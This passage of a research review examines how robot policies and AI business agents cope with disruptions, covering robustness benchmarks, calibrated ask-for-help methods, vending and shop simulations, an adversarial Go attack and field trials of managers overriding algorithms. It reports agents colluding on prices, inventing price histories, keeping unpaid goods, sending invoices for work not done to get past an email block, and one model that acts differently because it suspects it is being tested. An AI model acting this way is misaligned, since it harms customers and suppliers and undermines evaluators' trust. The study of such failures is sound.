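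Fei and colleagues looked more closely at two of the milder results. Some models may tolerate poor lighting because they have a second camera on the robot's wrist, close to the object. When the researchers blacked out both cameras, success fell almost to zero, but when they blacked out only the main camera, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of attempts. In the layout tests, five models did nearly as well as before when the researchers added irrelevant objects. Success dropped much further when the target was in a new place, which suggests the models had partly learned places rather than objects.

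These results support P2, but they depend on how large a change the testers chose. Fei and colleagues describe their changes as modest, yet some double the camera's distance or swing it through a wide angle. The newer models also did much better. From a new starting pose, π0 almost always failed, while π0.5 succeeded three-quarters of the time.

### Shifted cameras and worn grippers

Tests with graded changes give a better idea of how much change a system can tolerate. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same and altered only the robot and its set-up, in 11 ways and at five levels of severity. For example, they rotated the main camera by 2 to 25 degrees and made the gripper pads up to 25 per cent smaller or larger. They ran the full test on eight models.

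Average success was 93 per cent with normal hardware and 91 per cent at the mildest level, then fell to 85, 77, 59 and 51 per cent at the next four levels. The models could therefore tolerate small amounts of drift, but not a substantially different set-up. At the middle level, the most damaging change was again a new camera position, 20 degrees round and a fifth closer or farther away, which cut success to about 45 per cent.

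When the arm received five commands a second instead of 20, average success fell to 15 per cent, although the pictures were as clear as before and the task was the same. At 20 commands a second, the arm completes only about 17 per cent of each movement before the next command arrives, so the models had learned to command large movements. At five commands a second, it completes about 64 per cent of each movement and overshoots.

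The researchers also checked that the changed tasks were still possible. In one fault, the arm moves up to 25 degrees off the commanded direction. They replayed human demonstrations with each command turned back by the same angle, and the arm succeeded about as often as a normal one. A controller with information about the fault could therefore have done the task. The models were given no such information, and most did not correct for the fault from their observations, which supports P3 within a single attempt. One exception was X-VLA, which lost less than one percentage point to this fault. It specifies where the hand should end up rather than how far it should move, so it can keep correcting its path. However, changes in camera position cut its success rate to 30 per cent on average.

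*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered more of the ways a working robot's information and commands can go wrong. Seven models were tested with 22 changes at three levels of severity. Their success rates ranged from 79 to 97 per cent without changes and from 40 to 63 per cent on average with them. Blocking part of the camera's view did the most harm, cutting success to a third of its normal rate, while an extra object on the table cut it to 78 per cent of normal. Some changes affected the models very differently. For example, motion blur cut one model's success to 2 per cent of its normal rate and another's to 69 per cent.

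The two studies had different results for errors in the arm's reported position. These errors were harmless in Cui and colleagues' test, even when the report was off by several centimetres, but were among the most damaging changes in Chen and colleagues' test. Both teams tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, so the choice of models does not explain the difference. The teams may have used different amounts of noise or connected the models to the simulator differently. Until the cause is known, neither result is a safe guide to how a faulty position sensor would affect a real robot.

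### Several changes at once

A disruption usually changes several things at once. If a warehouse moves into a temporary building, for example, the lights, camera mounts and shelf positions may all be different. Sawada and Kasahara therefore tested six models on 400 fixed set-ups, first with each of six changes separately and then with all six together.

At the middle level of severity, OpenVLA-OFT passed all six separate tests but failed the combined one in 54 of the 400 set-ups. In another 55, it failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. The two groups almost cancel out, so you can't tell from the overall success rate that the result changed in more than a quarter of the set-ups. The first group matters more to someone buying a robot, because testing one change at a time would not have revealed those failures.

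Across all models and levels, up to 34.5 per cent of results changed in this way. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because three of the models choose their movements partly at random and can fail on a second try at the same set-up. Sawada and Kasahara reran those three and found similar rates of reversal, but chance would also produce similar rates. OpenVLA-OFT is not one of the three, so its 109 reversals are harder to attribute to chance.

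### Clutter and furnished rooms

LIBERO's tables are fairly tidy. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of clutter by giving a simulated two-armed robot 80 tasks in four furnished rooms, including an office and two kitchens, and then placing between 6 and 15 objects in the path the arms would normally take. The clutter reduced π0.5's success rate from 70 to 61 per cent and had a similar effect on two other models. The first six objects caused most of the decline.

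In cluttered rooms, π0.5 finished the task without a significant collision in only 48 per cent of attempts. In about one in five of the tasks it finished, it knocked or pushed something it should have left alone, so an operator who tracked only finished tasks would overestimate how well the robot still suited the job.

The changes ranked differently by harm than they did in LIBERO-Plus. Rewording the instruction lowered success by 6 to 8 percentage points, while blur, new lighting and small shifts of the image slightly raised it. The largest image shift was five pixels, so the test is weak evidence of how the models would handle a camera on a new mount. The models had also trained on these same rooms. Each room had 20 tasks, so a model probably had to use the instruction to know which one to do, which would make it more sensitive to wording.

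### What training on the changes can fix

Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on 8,000 demonstrations in tidy rooms, and it succeeded only 24 per cent of the time on a selection of tasks in cluttered rooms. When they trained it on the same number of demonstrations in cluttered rooms instead, its success rate was 55 per cent. This version also did nearly as well in tidy rooms as the one trained there, although none of its demonstrations came from tidy rooms.

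Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 56 to 93 per cent with a changed camera, but only from 22 to 30 per cent with a new starting pose. Cui and colleagues then ran the retrained model in their hardware tests. It did better than ordinary OpenVLA-OFT when they altered the main camera, but no more than 2 percentage points better on anything else. Twisting the wrist camera impaired it as much as before, because its training had varied only the main camera.

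The argument that broad training makes a changed task familiar therefore holds for the kinds of change that the training included, but only weakly for other kinds. People still have a role, which is to think of a change and collect demonstrations for it, possibly months before it happens. The models also did not learn during testing, so the results support P3 for the first hours after a change, but they do not show whether a robot that kept learning from its failures would have recovered by the end of the week.

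### Do ordinary scores predict robustness?

Wang and colleagues compared six robot-control models whose scores on the standard LIBERO tasks were within 1.6 percentage points of each other. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew to 14.6 points when the scene or the robot's pose changed, and to 31 points when the instructions were reworded. π0.5 had the lowest standard score and the highest robustness score, while Xiaomi-Robotics-0 came first on the standard tasks and fifth on the changed ones.

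Across all six models, the rank correlation between ordinary success and robustness was −0.37, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. With so few models, removing just π0.5 changes the correlation to about 0.1, so the data do not show that better models are more fragile. They show only that differences of a point or so at the top of the scale barely predict how a model will handle change.

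Larger differences in scores on the practised task are a better guide to how robots will handle changes. In Chen and colleagues' test, success on the unchanged task ranged from 79 to 97 per cent, and the models ranked in nearly the same order with changes as without them, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. A low score on the practised task is therefore a good reason to expect trouble elsewhere. To choose among robots that all score 97 per cent, a buyer would need to test them on the changes they are likely to meet.

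### A new instruction and the old movement

For a business that changes its products, the most worrying failure is a robot that gets a new order and carries out the old one. Fei and colleagues first suspected this when some models did surprisingly well with reworded instructions. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, its success rate hardly changed on the set of tasks involving different objects. They then asked it to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, with both in the scene. Its success rate dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the soup.

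A related test, LIBERO-PRO, measures separately how well robots handle reworded instructions and changed goals. One changed goal was to put the wine bottle on the stove instead of the rack, with the same objects in the same places. Yang and colleagues quote official success rates for π0.5 of 95.8 per cent with reworded instructions and 0.8 per cent with changed goals. Their own model succeeded 20 per cent of the time with changed goals. A robot can therefore seem to understand instructions when it has mostly learned which movement goes with which scene.

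Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found the same failure on a physical arm. In one of their four scenarios, the robot learned to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 centimetres. The researchers then told it to rotate the banana. π0.5 scored 95.8 per cent on the combinations it had learned and 38.2 per cent on the swapped ones. The scoring gave one point for going to the right object, one for the right movement and one for finishing the task, so a robot that always went to the right object but then made the wrong movement would score 33 per cent. π0.5 scored close to that because it usually found the banana but moved it back instead of rotating it.

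Much of this comes from the training data. Each scenario had only 16 demonstrations of each combination, and the banana always appeared with the same movement, so the model could copy every demonstration perfectly without using the verb. The shop's program had the same problem with closed roads. A robot trained on many movements with each object might do better.

Tsagkas and colleagues also built a model that handles the object's location and the type of movement separately, and hides the pictures from part of the model during half of its training. It scored 91.7 per cent on swapped combinations. But in simulation, a version of this model fell from 89 to 10 per cent success when the camera moved, because it had learned which hand movement goes with each position in the picture. The optimised forest had a similar weakness.

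### Unfamiliar objects and rooms

Physical tests of changed conditions are much smaller than the simulations. Tsagkas and colleagues tested their own model on objects it had not seen in training, such as a drinks can and a tube of toothpaste in place of corn and an aubergine. Its score fell by only 8 points. It made the right movement every time, but it finished fewer tasks because the new shapes needed a different grip. When they added three to five objects to the table, the score fell by 14 to 17 points, mainly because the gripper closed in the wrong place.

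Like the simulations, these results suggest that clutter causes trouble and that a model may repeat a trained movement. Six attempts at each combination are too few to confirm the size of the effects. Yang and colleagues ran a larger physical trial, with seven tasks on four robots and 50 attempts at each task. Their model succeeded in 70 to 100 per cent of attempts at tasks such as sorting blocks and packing a box. But the team kept the camera layout from training and did not vary the conditions, so the trial shows how well robots can do in a prepared setting.

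Neither team reports a test in an unfamiliar room. Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that robots running π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, which counts against a strong reading of P3. A new home also changes the furniture, lighting and layout at once. But the developers trained the model for this purpose on data from many homes, and the robot brought its own cameras, which removed the change that hurt performance most in simulation.

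### The missing human

None of these studies had a person attempt the same changed tasks, so they leave P4 untested. A person at the table could probably pick up a soup tin under a different lamp, and a moved camera wouldn't affect her because she uses her own eyes and hands. If she had to control the arm from another room using the moved camera's picture, she might make some of the same mistakes as the robot. Companies that rely on remote operators would need to test people in that remote setup, which would be fairly easy because the simulators already exist and an attempt takes less than half a minute.

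The replayed demonstrations in Cui and colleagues' study come closest to testing whether a person could take over. They show that human movements can still solve the task once somebody has corrected them for the fault, but not how long a person would take to notice that the arm was going 25 degrees off course or to learn to compensate.

### How a robot can decide to ask for help

A robot doesn't have to cope with every change if it can tell when it is unsure and ask a person for help. The difficulty is deciding how unsure it should be before it asks. In 2023, researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind published KnowNo, a method that sets this threshold from past cases.

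Suppose a robot has to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. A language model lists possible actions as a multiple-choice question, and the probability it assigns to each answer is that action's score. The robot then needs a threshold, which its developers work out in advance:

1. They collect 99 past cases in which they know the right action, and note the score that the model gave to it in each.
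2. They decide how often they will accept losing the right action, say 10 per cent of the time.
3. They sort the 99 scores and take the tenth lowest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.2.

In the kitchen, the robot keeps every action that scores at least 0.2. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. If the plastic bowl scores 0.45 and the metal one 0.35, both remain, and the robot asks which one the person means. If no action is left, it also asks the person for help.

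For N past cases and an accepted error rate ε, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is ε(N + 1) rounded down. The method then guarantees that

P(the right action is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, the score of its right action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99. It falls below the tenth lowest old score only if it takes one of the bottom ten places, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the robot then asks for help more often.

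KnowNo was tested in simulation and on physical robots, including one in an office kitchen. People assist the robots remotely rather than take over, and KnowNo reached the target success rates with 10 to 24 per cent less of this help than the methods it was compared with.

### Why a disruption can break the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if new cases are of the same kind as the calibration cases. Suppose nine out of ten calibration cases were easy, and the right action passed the threshold in 95 per cent of the easy cases and 45 per cent of the hard ones. The average is the promised 90 per cent. If a disruption makes half of all cases hard, the average drops to 70 per cent, even though the robot has got no worse at either easy or hard cases. A new type of case, such as a product with unfamiliar packaging, could lower the average further, because its scores may be unrelated to the old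 ones.

The dangerous case is when only one action is above the threshold and it is wrong, because the robot then goes ahead without asking and the person who was supposed to help never hears about it. Asking for help answers P3 well for everyday ambiguity, such as the two bowls, but less reliably for the disruptions Sheffi has in mind.

Developers can recalibrate with cases from after the change, but only once someone has realised that the old cases no longer apply. For an error rate of 10 per cent, they need at least nine cases with known right answers. With exactly nine, the threshold is the lowest of the nine scores, so the robot is likely to ask many questions. That may be a sensible way to start after a flood or a move to a new building, if enough people are available to answer.

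More recent work tries to teach robots to recognise tasks they can't do. Yang and colleagues note that most models learn only from successful demonstrations, so they have no examples in which the right response is to do nothing. Asked for objects that were not in the scene, a model trained in the usual way kept moving, grasping an unrelated plate or knocking over a bottle. After the team added 240 examples in which the instruction did not match the scene and the right response was to keep still, the arm moved in about 41 per cent of video frames, which was better but far from safe.

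They did much better by also training the model to describe the scene and judge whether the instruction fitted it. This check stopped 166 of 180 impossible attempts and let through all 20 possible ones. However, a check that wrongly stopped one possible task in ten would still let all 20 through about 12 per cent of the time. The check stops the robot without consulting anyone, and it has no calibrated guarantee. An earlier version blocked every task, including the possible ones. Its examples of impossible instructions all came from one set of scenes and its possible ones from elsewhere, so it had learned to recognise the scenes instead of checking the instructions.

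## Simulations and trials: software agents facing shocks, new rules and rivals

The robot arms had broad training, but they mostly practised moving objects. Large language models have learned from much more varied material, including accounts of floods, strikes, price wars and bankruptcies. One reply to Sheffi is therefore that he describes older machines, and that general AI removes the problem of narrowness. Researchers have tested this reply by giving language models unfamiliar games, simulated businesses and a few real shops to run. In these tests the models work as *agents*, which means they pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as sending emails or changing prices, and respond to the results.

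An agent may adapt when conditions change. If it doesn't, it can still stop or call a person, provided it detects that it is failing. Otherwise, an agent that orders stock, for example, will keep ordering until someone checks the accounts.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says in *ARC-AGI-3* that the games avoid language and outside knowledge, so an agent can't succeed by recalling facts.

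According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public tried the games, and people could solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so an agent loses marks if it needs much more trial and error than a typical successful player.

Every leading model scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026, The Decoder reported. On 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The organisers had made the baseline more lenient in April by no longer using the second-best human run, for reasons given in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. That change probably explains little of the rise, because the earlier GPT-6 Astra already needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about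 half as many on average.

GPT-6 Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what the rules seemed to be and which moves to make next. In a separate trial, it could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote four programs: one to find a route, one for combat, one to predict the guards' patrols and one to compare its predictions with what happened.

That last program is directly relevant to P3, because a wrong prediction reveals a change even when the inputs look normal. The shop's ordering program could make the same check by comparing each day's forecast with that day's sales.

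The scores depend heavily on what an agent can remember. ARC Prize's standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative set-up uses the developer's own software, which also preserves the model's earlier reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports large gaps between scores from the two set-ups, and ARC Prize's own figures for GPT-6 Astra follow the same pattern.

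| Model | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the standard setup. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. A company could therefore buy an adaptable model and lose much of the benefit by connecting it to software that discards its reasoning.

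Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model released in October 2026, scored 89 per cent on the first ARC test, which consists of still puzzles, but under 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Yet a smaller model can do well with the right software around it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that ran without internet access on a single graphics card. It tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions and saved the confirmed and rejected rules in files. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games.

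These results are strong evidence against P3 as a general claim about software. They also weaken P4, because people no longer have an advantage on this test, except perhaps in price. A full run of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000, while the human players received roughly $13 per game before bonuses. But each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and a mistake only wastes a move, whereas a shop that experiments with its prices loses money when it gets them wrong.

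### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500, and its score is the money in its account after a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, order stock and set prices. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, this version added dishonest suppliers and delivery problems. Suppliers can also go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time.

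GPT-6 Astra ended the year with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The older Claude Opus 5 made $11,182, so a newer model isn't always better at running a shop, though results vary enough between runs that the difference may be chance.

No person took over in any of these runs, yet the agents multiplied their starting money many times over, so they must have coped with at least some of the disruptions. Their final balances don't show how well they coped, because some of the losses were unavoidable. Measuring that would require a second set of runs with the same customers but no supplier failures.

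Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times the best average so far. This figure is a calculation, not a result that a person has achieved. In the original Vending-Bench, from 2025, a human player finished with $844 after five hours, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,218. One player with no practice is very little evidence for or against P4.

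In one run, the same early model wrongly concluded that its deliveries had gone astray and tried to close the business. When the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, the agent treated the fee as a crime and wrote to the FBI. It had noticed that something was wrong, but its explanation was so far off that a manager alerted by such an agent would have had to work out the real problem from scratch.

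### The beer game

Researchers have much better human data for the beer game, an exercise that MIT developed around 1960 to teach people about supply chains. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each week, every player ships beer to the next player down the chain and orders more from the one above. An order takes about four weeks to arrive. Each case in storage costs a player $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1.

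Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks, then eight a week until the end of the game. Sheffi leaves this kind of step change to people, but they handle it badly. In 1989 John Sterman, who studies how managers make decisions, analysed 11 teams. Their average cost was $2,028, compared with $204 for a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

Most players forgot about beer that was already on its way. Suppose a wholesaler is ten cases short and orders ten more. Nothing arrives the next week, so she orders another ten, and does the same for two more weeks. She has ordered 40 cases to fill a gap of ten, and storing the surplus costs her $15 a week. Her supplier sees a jump in demand and makes the same mistake on a larger scale.

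A rule can avoid this by counting outstanding orders as stock. If the wholesaler wants enough stock and orders to cover five weeks of demand, her target rises from 20 cases to 40 when demand doubles. She orders the extra 20 once, and after that only the eight she sells each week.

In 2025, Carol Long, David Simchi-Levi and colleagues reported in *Harvard Business Review* that teams of AI agents had reduced costs in the game by up to 67 per cent compared with teams of students. The agents' performance depended on which model they used and what information they shared. If the students did about as badly as Sterman's teams, even the best agents' costs would have been roughly three times those of his simple rule.

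Narrow programs can also do well here. In a study published in 2022, Afshin Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues trained a neural network to play one position. It came close to the best known rule when its teammates ordered sensibly, and beat that rule when they ordered like Sterman's players. Its designers had included erratic human behaviour in its training, so it was fitted to a task that included people's mistakes.

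The beer game is the clearest evidence against P4 in this group of tests, though it's easy to read too much into it. The players were mostly new to the job and could not talk to each other, whereas a real wholesaler would phone the retailer to ask what was happening. The language models had probably also encountered the game in their training data, since business schools have taught it for decades. The game tests whether an agent avoids overreacting to a familiar kind of shock.

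### Rivals at the same location

In the competitive version of Vending-Bench, several agents run vending machines at the same location, so each agent's best price depends on what the others charge. Andon Labs ran four of these games with the three models it had just tested individually.

| Model | Average alone | Average with two rivals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
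| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Competition reduced every agent's balance, as it would for human shopkeepers sharing customers, but all three stayed well in profit. Unlike the two booksellers' pricing programs, these agents can at least question their own rules.

Some agents also misused this freedom. In an earlier set of games, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms, and began to coordinate prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Andon Labs found no collusion in the September games, but all three agents deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories to use in negotiations, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

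These tactics count as good adaptation in the simulation because they can raise the bank balance, but a real company could face prosecution for fixing prices. An agent's fit to its task also depends on legal and ethical limits that the score leaves out, and an agent that tracks only its balance would not detect that it had crossed them.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

A rival can also search for a system's weak points. The best-studied case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is much stronger than any human professional.

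In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues described a way to beat the Go program KataGo. They trained a second program, the adversary, by rewarding it for winning games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could consult the copy to predict KataGo's replies. Because KataGo did not learn from these games, the adversary could keep exploiting any weakness it found.

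The attack that emerged has four stages:

1. The adversary makes a small, secure group of stones in an area that KataGo is likely to surround.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's own stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late to save the ring, and then loses the whole group.

The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. It otherwise played poorly, and amateurs could beat it. Its trick was simple enough for people to understand and copy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, studied the adversary's games and won 14 out of 15 against a program based on KataGo, without computer help. He told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that the program did not notice the danger even when he had almost finished surrounding its stones.

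The rules, the board and the goal were the same as in KataGo's training, but its opponent had steered the game into positions that self-play had hardly ever produced. Despite its excellent record, KataGo failed without detecting the problem.

Defences have only partly helped. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three: training KataGo on examples of the ring attack, training it through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and replacing its neural network with a different type. Some of the defended programs could resist the original attack. The researchers then trained new adversaries, which won 91, 81 and 78 per cent of their games against the three programs. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

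The case gives P4 some unusual support. A club player watching KataGo could see that the ring was in danger, although she would lose almost every ordinary game to the program. She should therefore override a move or two and let KataGo play the rest, because a full takeover would lose nearly all of the program's strength.

### Shops with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a small shop to run in Anthropic's San Francisco office and called the agent Claudius. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which were to make a profit by stocking popular products, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, write notes, set prices and chat with customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* describes how the work was divided in the company's office shops: the agents made the business decisions,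 and people helped with ordering and restocked the machines for a fee.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes Claudius, an AI agent that ran a small shop. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but customers talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

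The second phase went much better, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic switched to newer models, gave the agent software for keeping customer records and opened machines in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was to make the agent follow a procedure, such as checking prices and delivery times before it answered a request. However, Anthropic kept changing the set-up throughout, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from people redesigning the job around them. The staff helped mainly by noticing what kept going wrong and changing the system, and they never took over running the shop.

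Employees also caught errors that the agents had missed. When one employee proposed a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, the agents were willing to go ahead until another mentioned a 1958 American law against trading onion futures. In a similar trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, the shop's agent bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ran out of money (Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*).

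These were models from 2025, but trials with real money in 2026 have also gone badly. In April, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. By mid-May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, some of it on one-off setup costs. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and bought tinned tomatoes that no dish used. On some days it ordered the bread too late, and the baristas adapted by taking sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs attributes the ordering mistakes to old orders dropping out of the text the model could see.

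In September, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) described seven agents that were each given $300 and a computer and told to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. This was adaptation in a narrow sense, because the agent had noticed the obstacle and found a way round it, but its operators had to cancel the invoices.

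In the newest trial, Andon Labs had three of the strongest models available, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each start five businesses on 30 November with $1,000 per business. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the rules allowed no human help. All 15 businesses lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have done better. Figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* show that the Claude businesses made 11 sales and lost an average of $203 each, while the Gemini businesses made one sale and lost an average of $256. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, though its businesses made no sales.

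Nobody ran a matching set of businesses for comparison, so the trial doesn't show that people do better. Most human founders would also have spent more than they had earned three days after opening. The trial also involved no disruption. It does suggest that a model that learns an unfamiliar game faster than most people can still do poorly at an open-ended job, where the goal is vague, feedback is slow and customers are free to ignore it. General training has removed much of the narrowness that P1 describes, but so far the evidence that this makes an agent a dependable manager comes almost entirely from simulations.

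### What a simulated shock leaves out

An agent may also behave differently because it suspects it is in a simulation. Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 新智元. During the run, the model recalled details from a paper about the test, including how the simulation calculates demand. It assumed a supplier's bankruptcy was staged and treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed only small orders, so it paid more than the wholesale price.

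The model was largely right, since the designers did put dishonest and failing suppliers into the test. But its suspicions make its score hard to interpret. Its caution may have come from them or simply from poor business sense. A different model might use the same knowledge to do better in the test than it would in a real shop.

The simulation's designers also choose which shocks can happen and which actions are available. In Vending-Bench, for example, they made it possible for a supplier to fail and gave the agent email, which it can use to contact another. In a real flood, the replacement supplier may be under water too, the driver may be looking after her children, and the best response may be one that no designer thought to allow, such as borrowing a neighbour's van.

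Most of these tests also leave out the handover to a person. An agent that must finish the year alone can't be rewarded for recognising that it needs help or penalised for asking too often. A useful trial would give the agent a manager to call, charge it for her time, and change the conditions without warning. The researchers could then count how many of its failures the agent reported, how many it missed, and how often the manager did better.

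## Field experiments: what happens when managers override algorithms

The agents in the simulated shops had no manager to call, so the simulations couldn't compare a manager's decisions with an algorithm's. Several companies have made that comparison with real products by letting managers' changes to an algorithm's decisions take effect in some cases and blocking them in others. If the cases are assigned at random, the two groups should differ only in whether the manager's or the algorithm's decision was used, so a difference in profit is good evidence on P4, the premise that a person would do better. Without such a test, a company sees only the results of the overrides its managers chose to make, and can't tell what the algorithm would have earned in the same cases.

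### Keeping car parts that an algorithm had flagged

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a US retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer had an algorithm that flagged underperforming products for removal from particular stores, using local car registrations, weather and sales history. Its merchants, the buyers who decide what the stores stock, could keep a flagged product on the shelf. They did so more than half the time, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*

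For each product, a random 15 per cent of the stores followed the algorithm and the other 85 per cent followed the merchants. One store could therefore stop selling a part while a store in the next town kept it. The trial ran for 12 months and involved more than 30,000 products, but the main analysis used only the 4,397 that the algorithm had flagged in at least 30 stores.

Profit meant the margin on units sold minus the cost of holding stock, which the company put at 25 per cent of a product's cost. If that is an annual rate, a part that costs 40 and sells for 60 costs 10 a year to keep, so it has to sell at least once every two years to break even. Many car parts sell very slowly, so it is easy to lose money by keeping the wrong ones. The measure seems to leave out what another product would have earned in the same shelf space. If so, a bad decision to keep a part cost more than the measured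 loss.

Overall, the merchants' overrides cut profitability by 5.77 per cent. They lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of products, but raised it by more than 23 per cent for products in their growth stage. The evidence for the growth-stage gain is stronger, as it was significant at the 1 per cent level in every robustness check, while the overall loss was significant only at the 10 per cent level in most of them.

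The merchants had an advantage with new parts because they were passing on manufacturers' sales data, which is more reliable than intuition. While a car is under warranty, dealers usually replace its parts and buy them directly from the manufacturers, so the retailer has no sales history for a part that is already selling elsewhere. The manufacturers know how it is selling, and Kesavan and Kushwaha learned from interviews that merchants and suppliers talk about this all the time.

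### Changing a forecast instead of a decision

A later trial had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, worked with a spare-parts chain whose inventory algorithm takes a demand forecast as its input. Merchants could change the machine-generated forecast before the algorithm used it for one group of products, but not for the other. Their changes raised profitability by 4.92 per cent on average. The trial covered 17,476 products, 96 suppliers and 24 merchants.

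Kesavan and colleagues also worked out when a merchant's changes make forecasts more accurate. If ε is the machine's error and η is the merchant's change, the variance of the error after the change is

σ²(ε) + σ²(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

The middle term is always positive, because any change adds some variation. The changes reduce the variance overall only if they offset the machine's errors by enough to outweigh this added variation, which requires cov(ε, η) to be below −½σ²(η). In the trial, the merchants' changes added about 2,361 to the variance and removed about 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770. A merchant with real knowledge could still make a forecast worse if she also made many changes unrelated to that knowledge.

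Merchants changed the forecasts for about four in five established products, but almost all the benefit came from a few of the biggest earners. When the researchers ranked products by gross margin (the previous year's unit sales times the margin on each unit), changes to the top tenth accounted for 66 per cent of the benefit and changes to the top fifth for 97 per cent. Changes to products between the 20th and 40th percentiles lowered profit. On these figures, the company would have gained slightly more if merchants had reviewed only the top three-tenths of products than it did when they could review everything.

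### Why the two trials disagree

Product age cannot explain why the two trials' results had opposite signs. In both trials merchants helped most with new products, and in the second these made up only 3 per cent of the total. The merchants' changes cut the mean squared error of the forecasts by about 60 per cent for growth products, but the error hardly changed for established ones. Profit also rose on established products with high gross margins, so the overall gain did not depend on new products alone.

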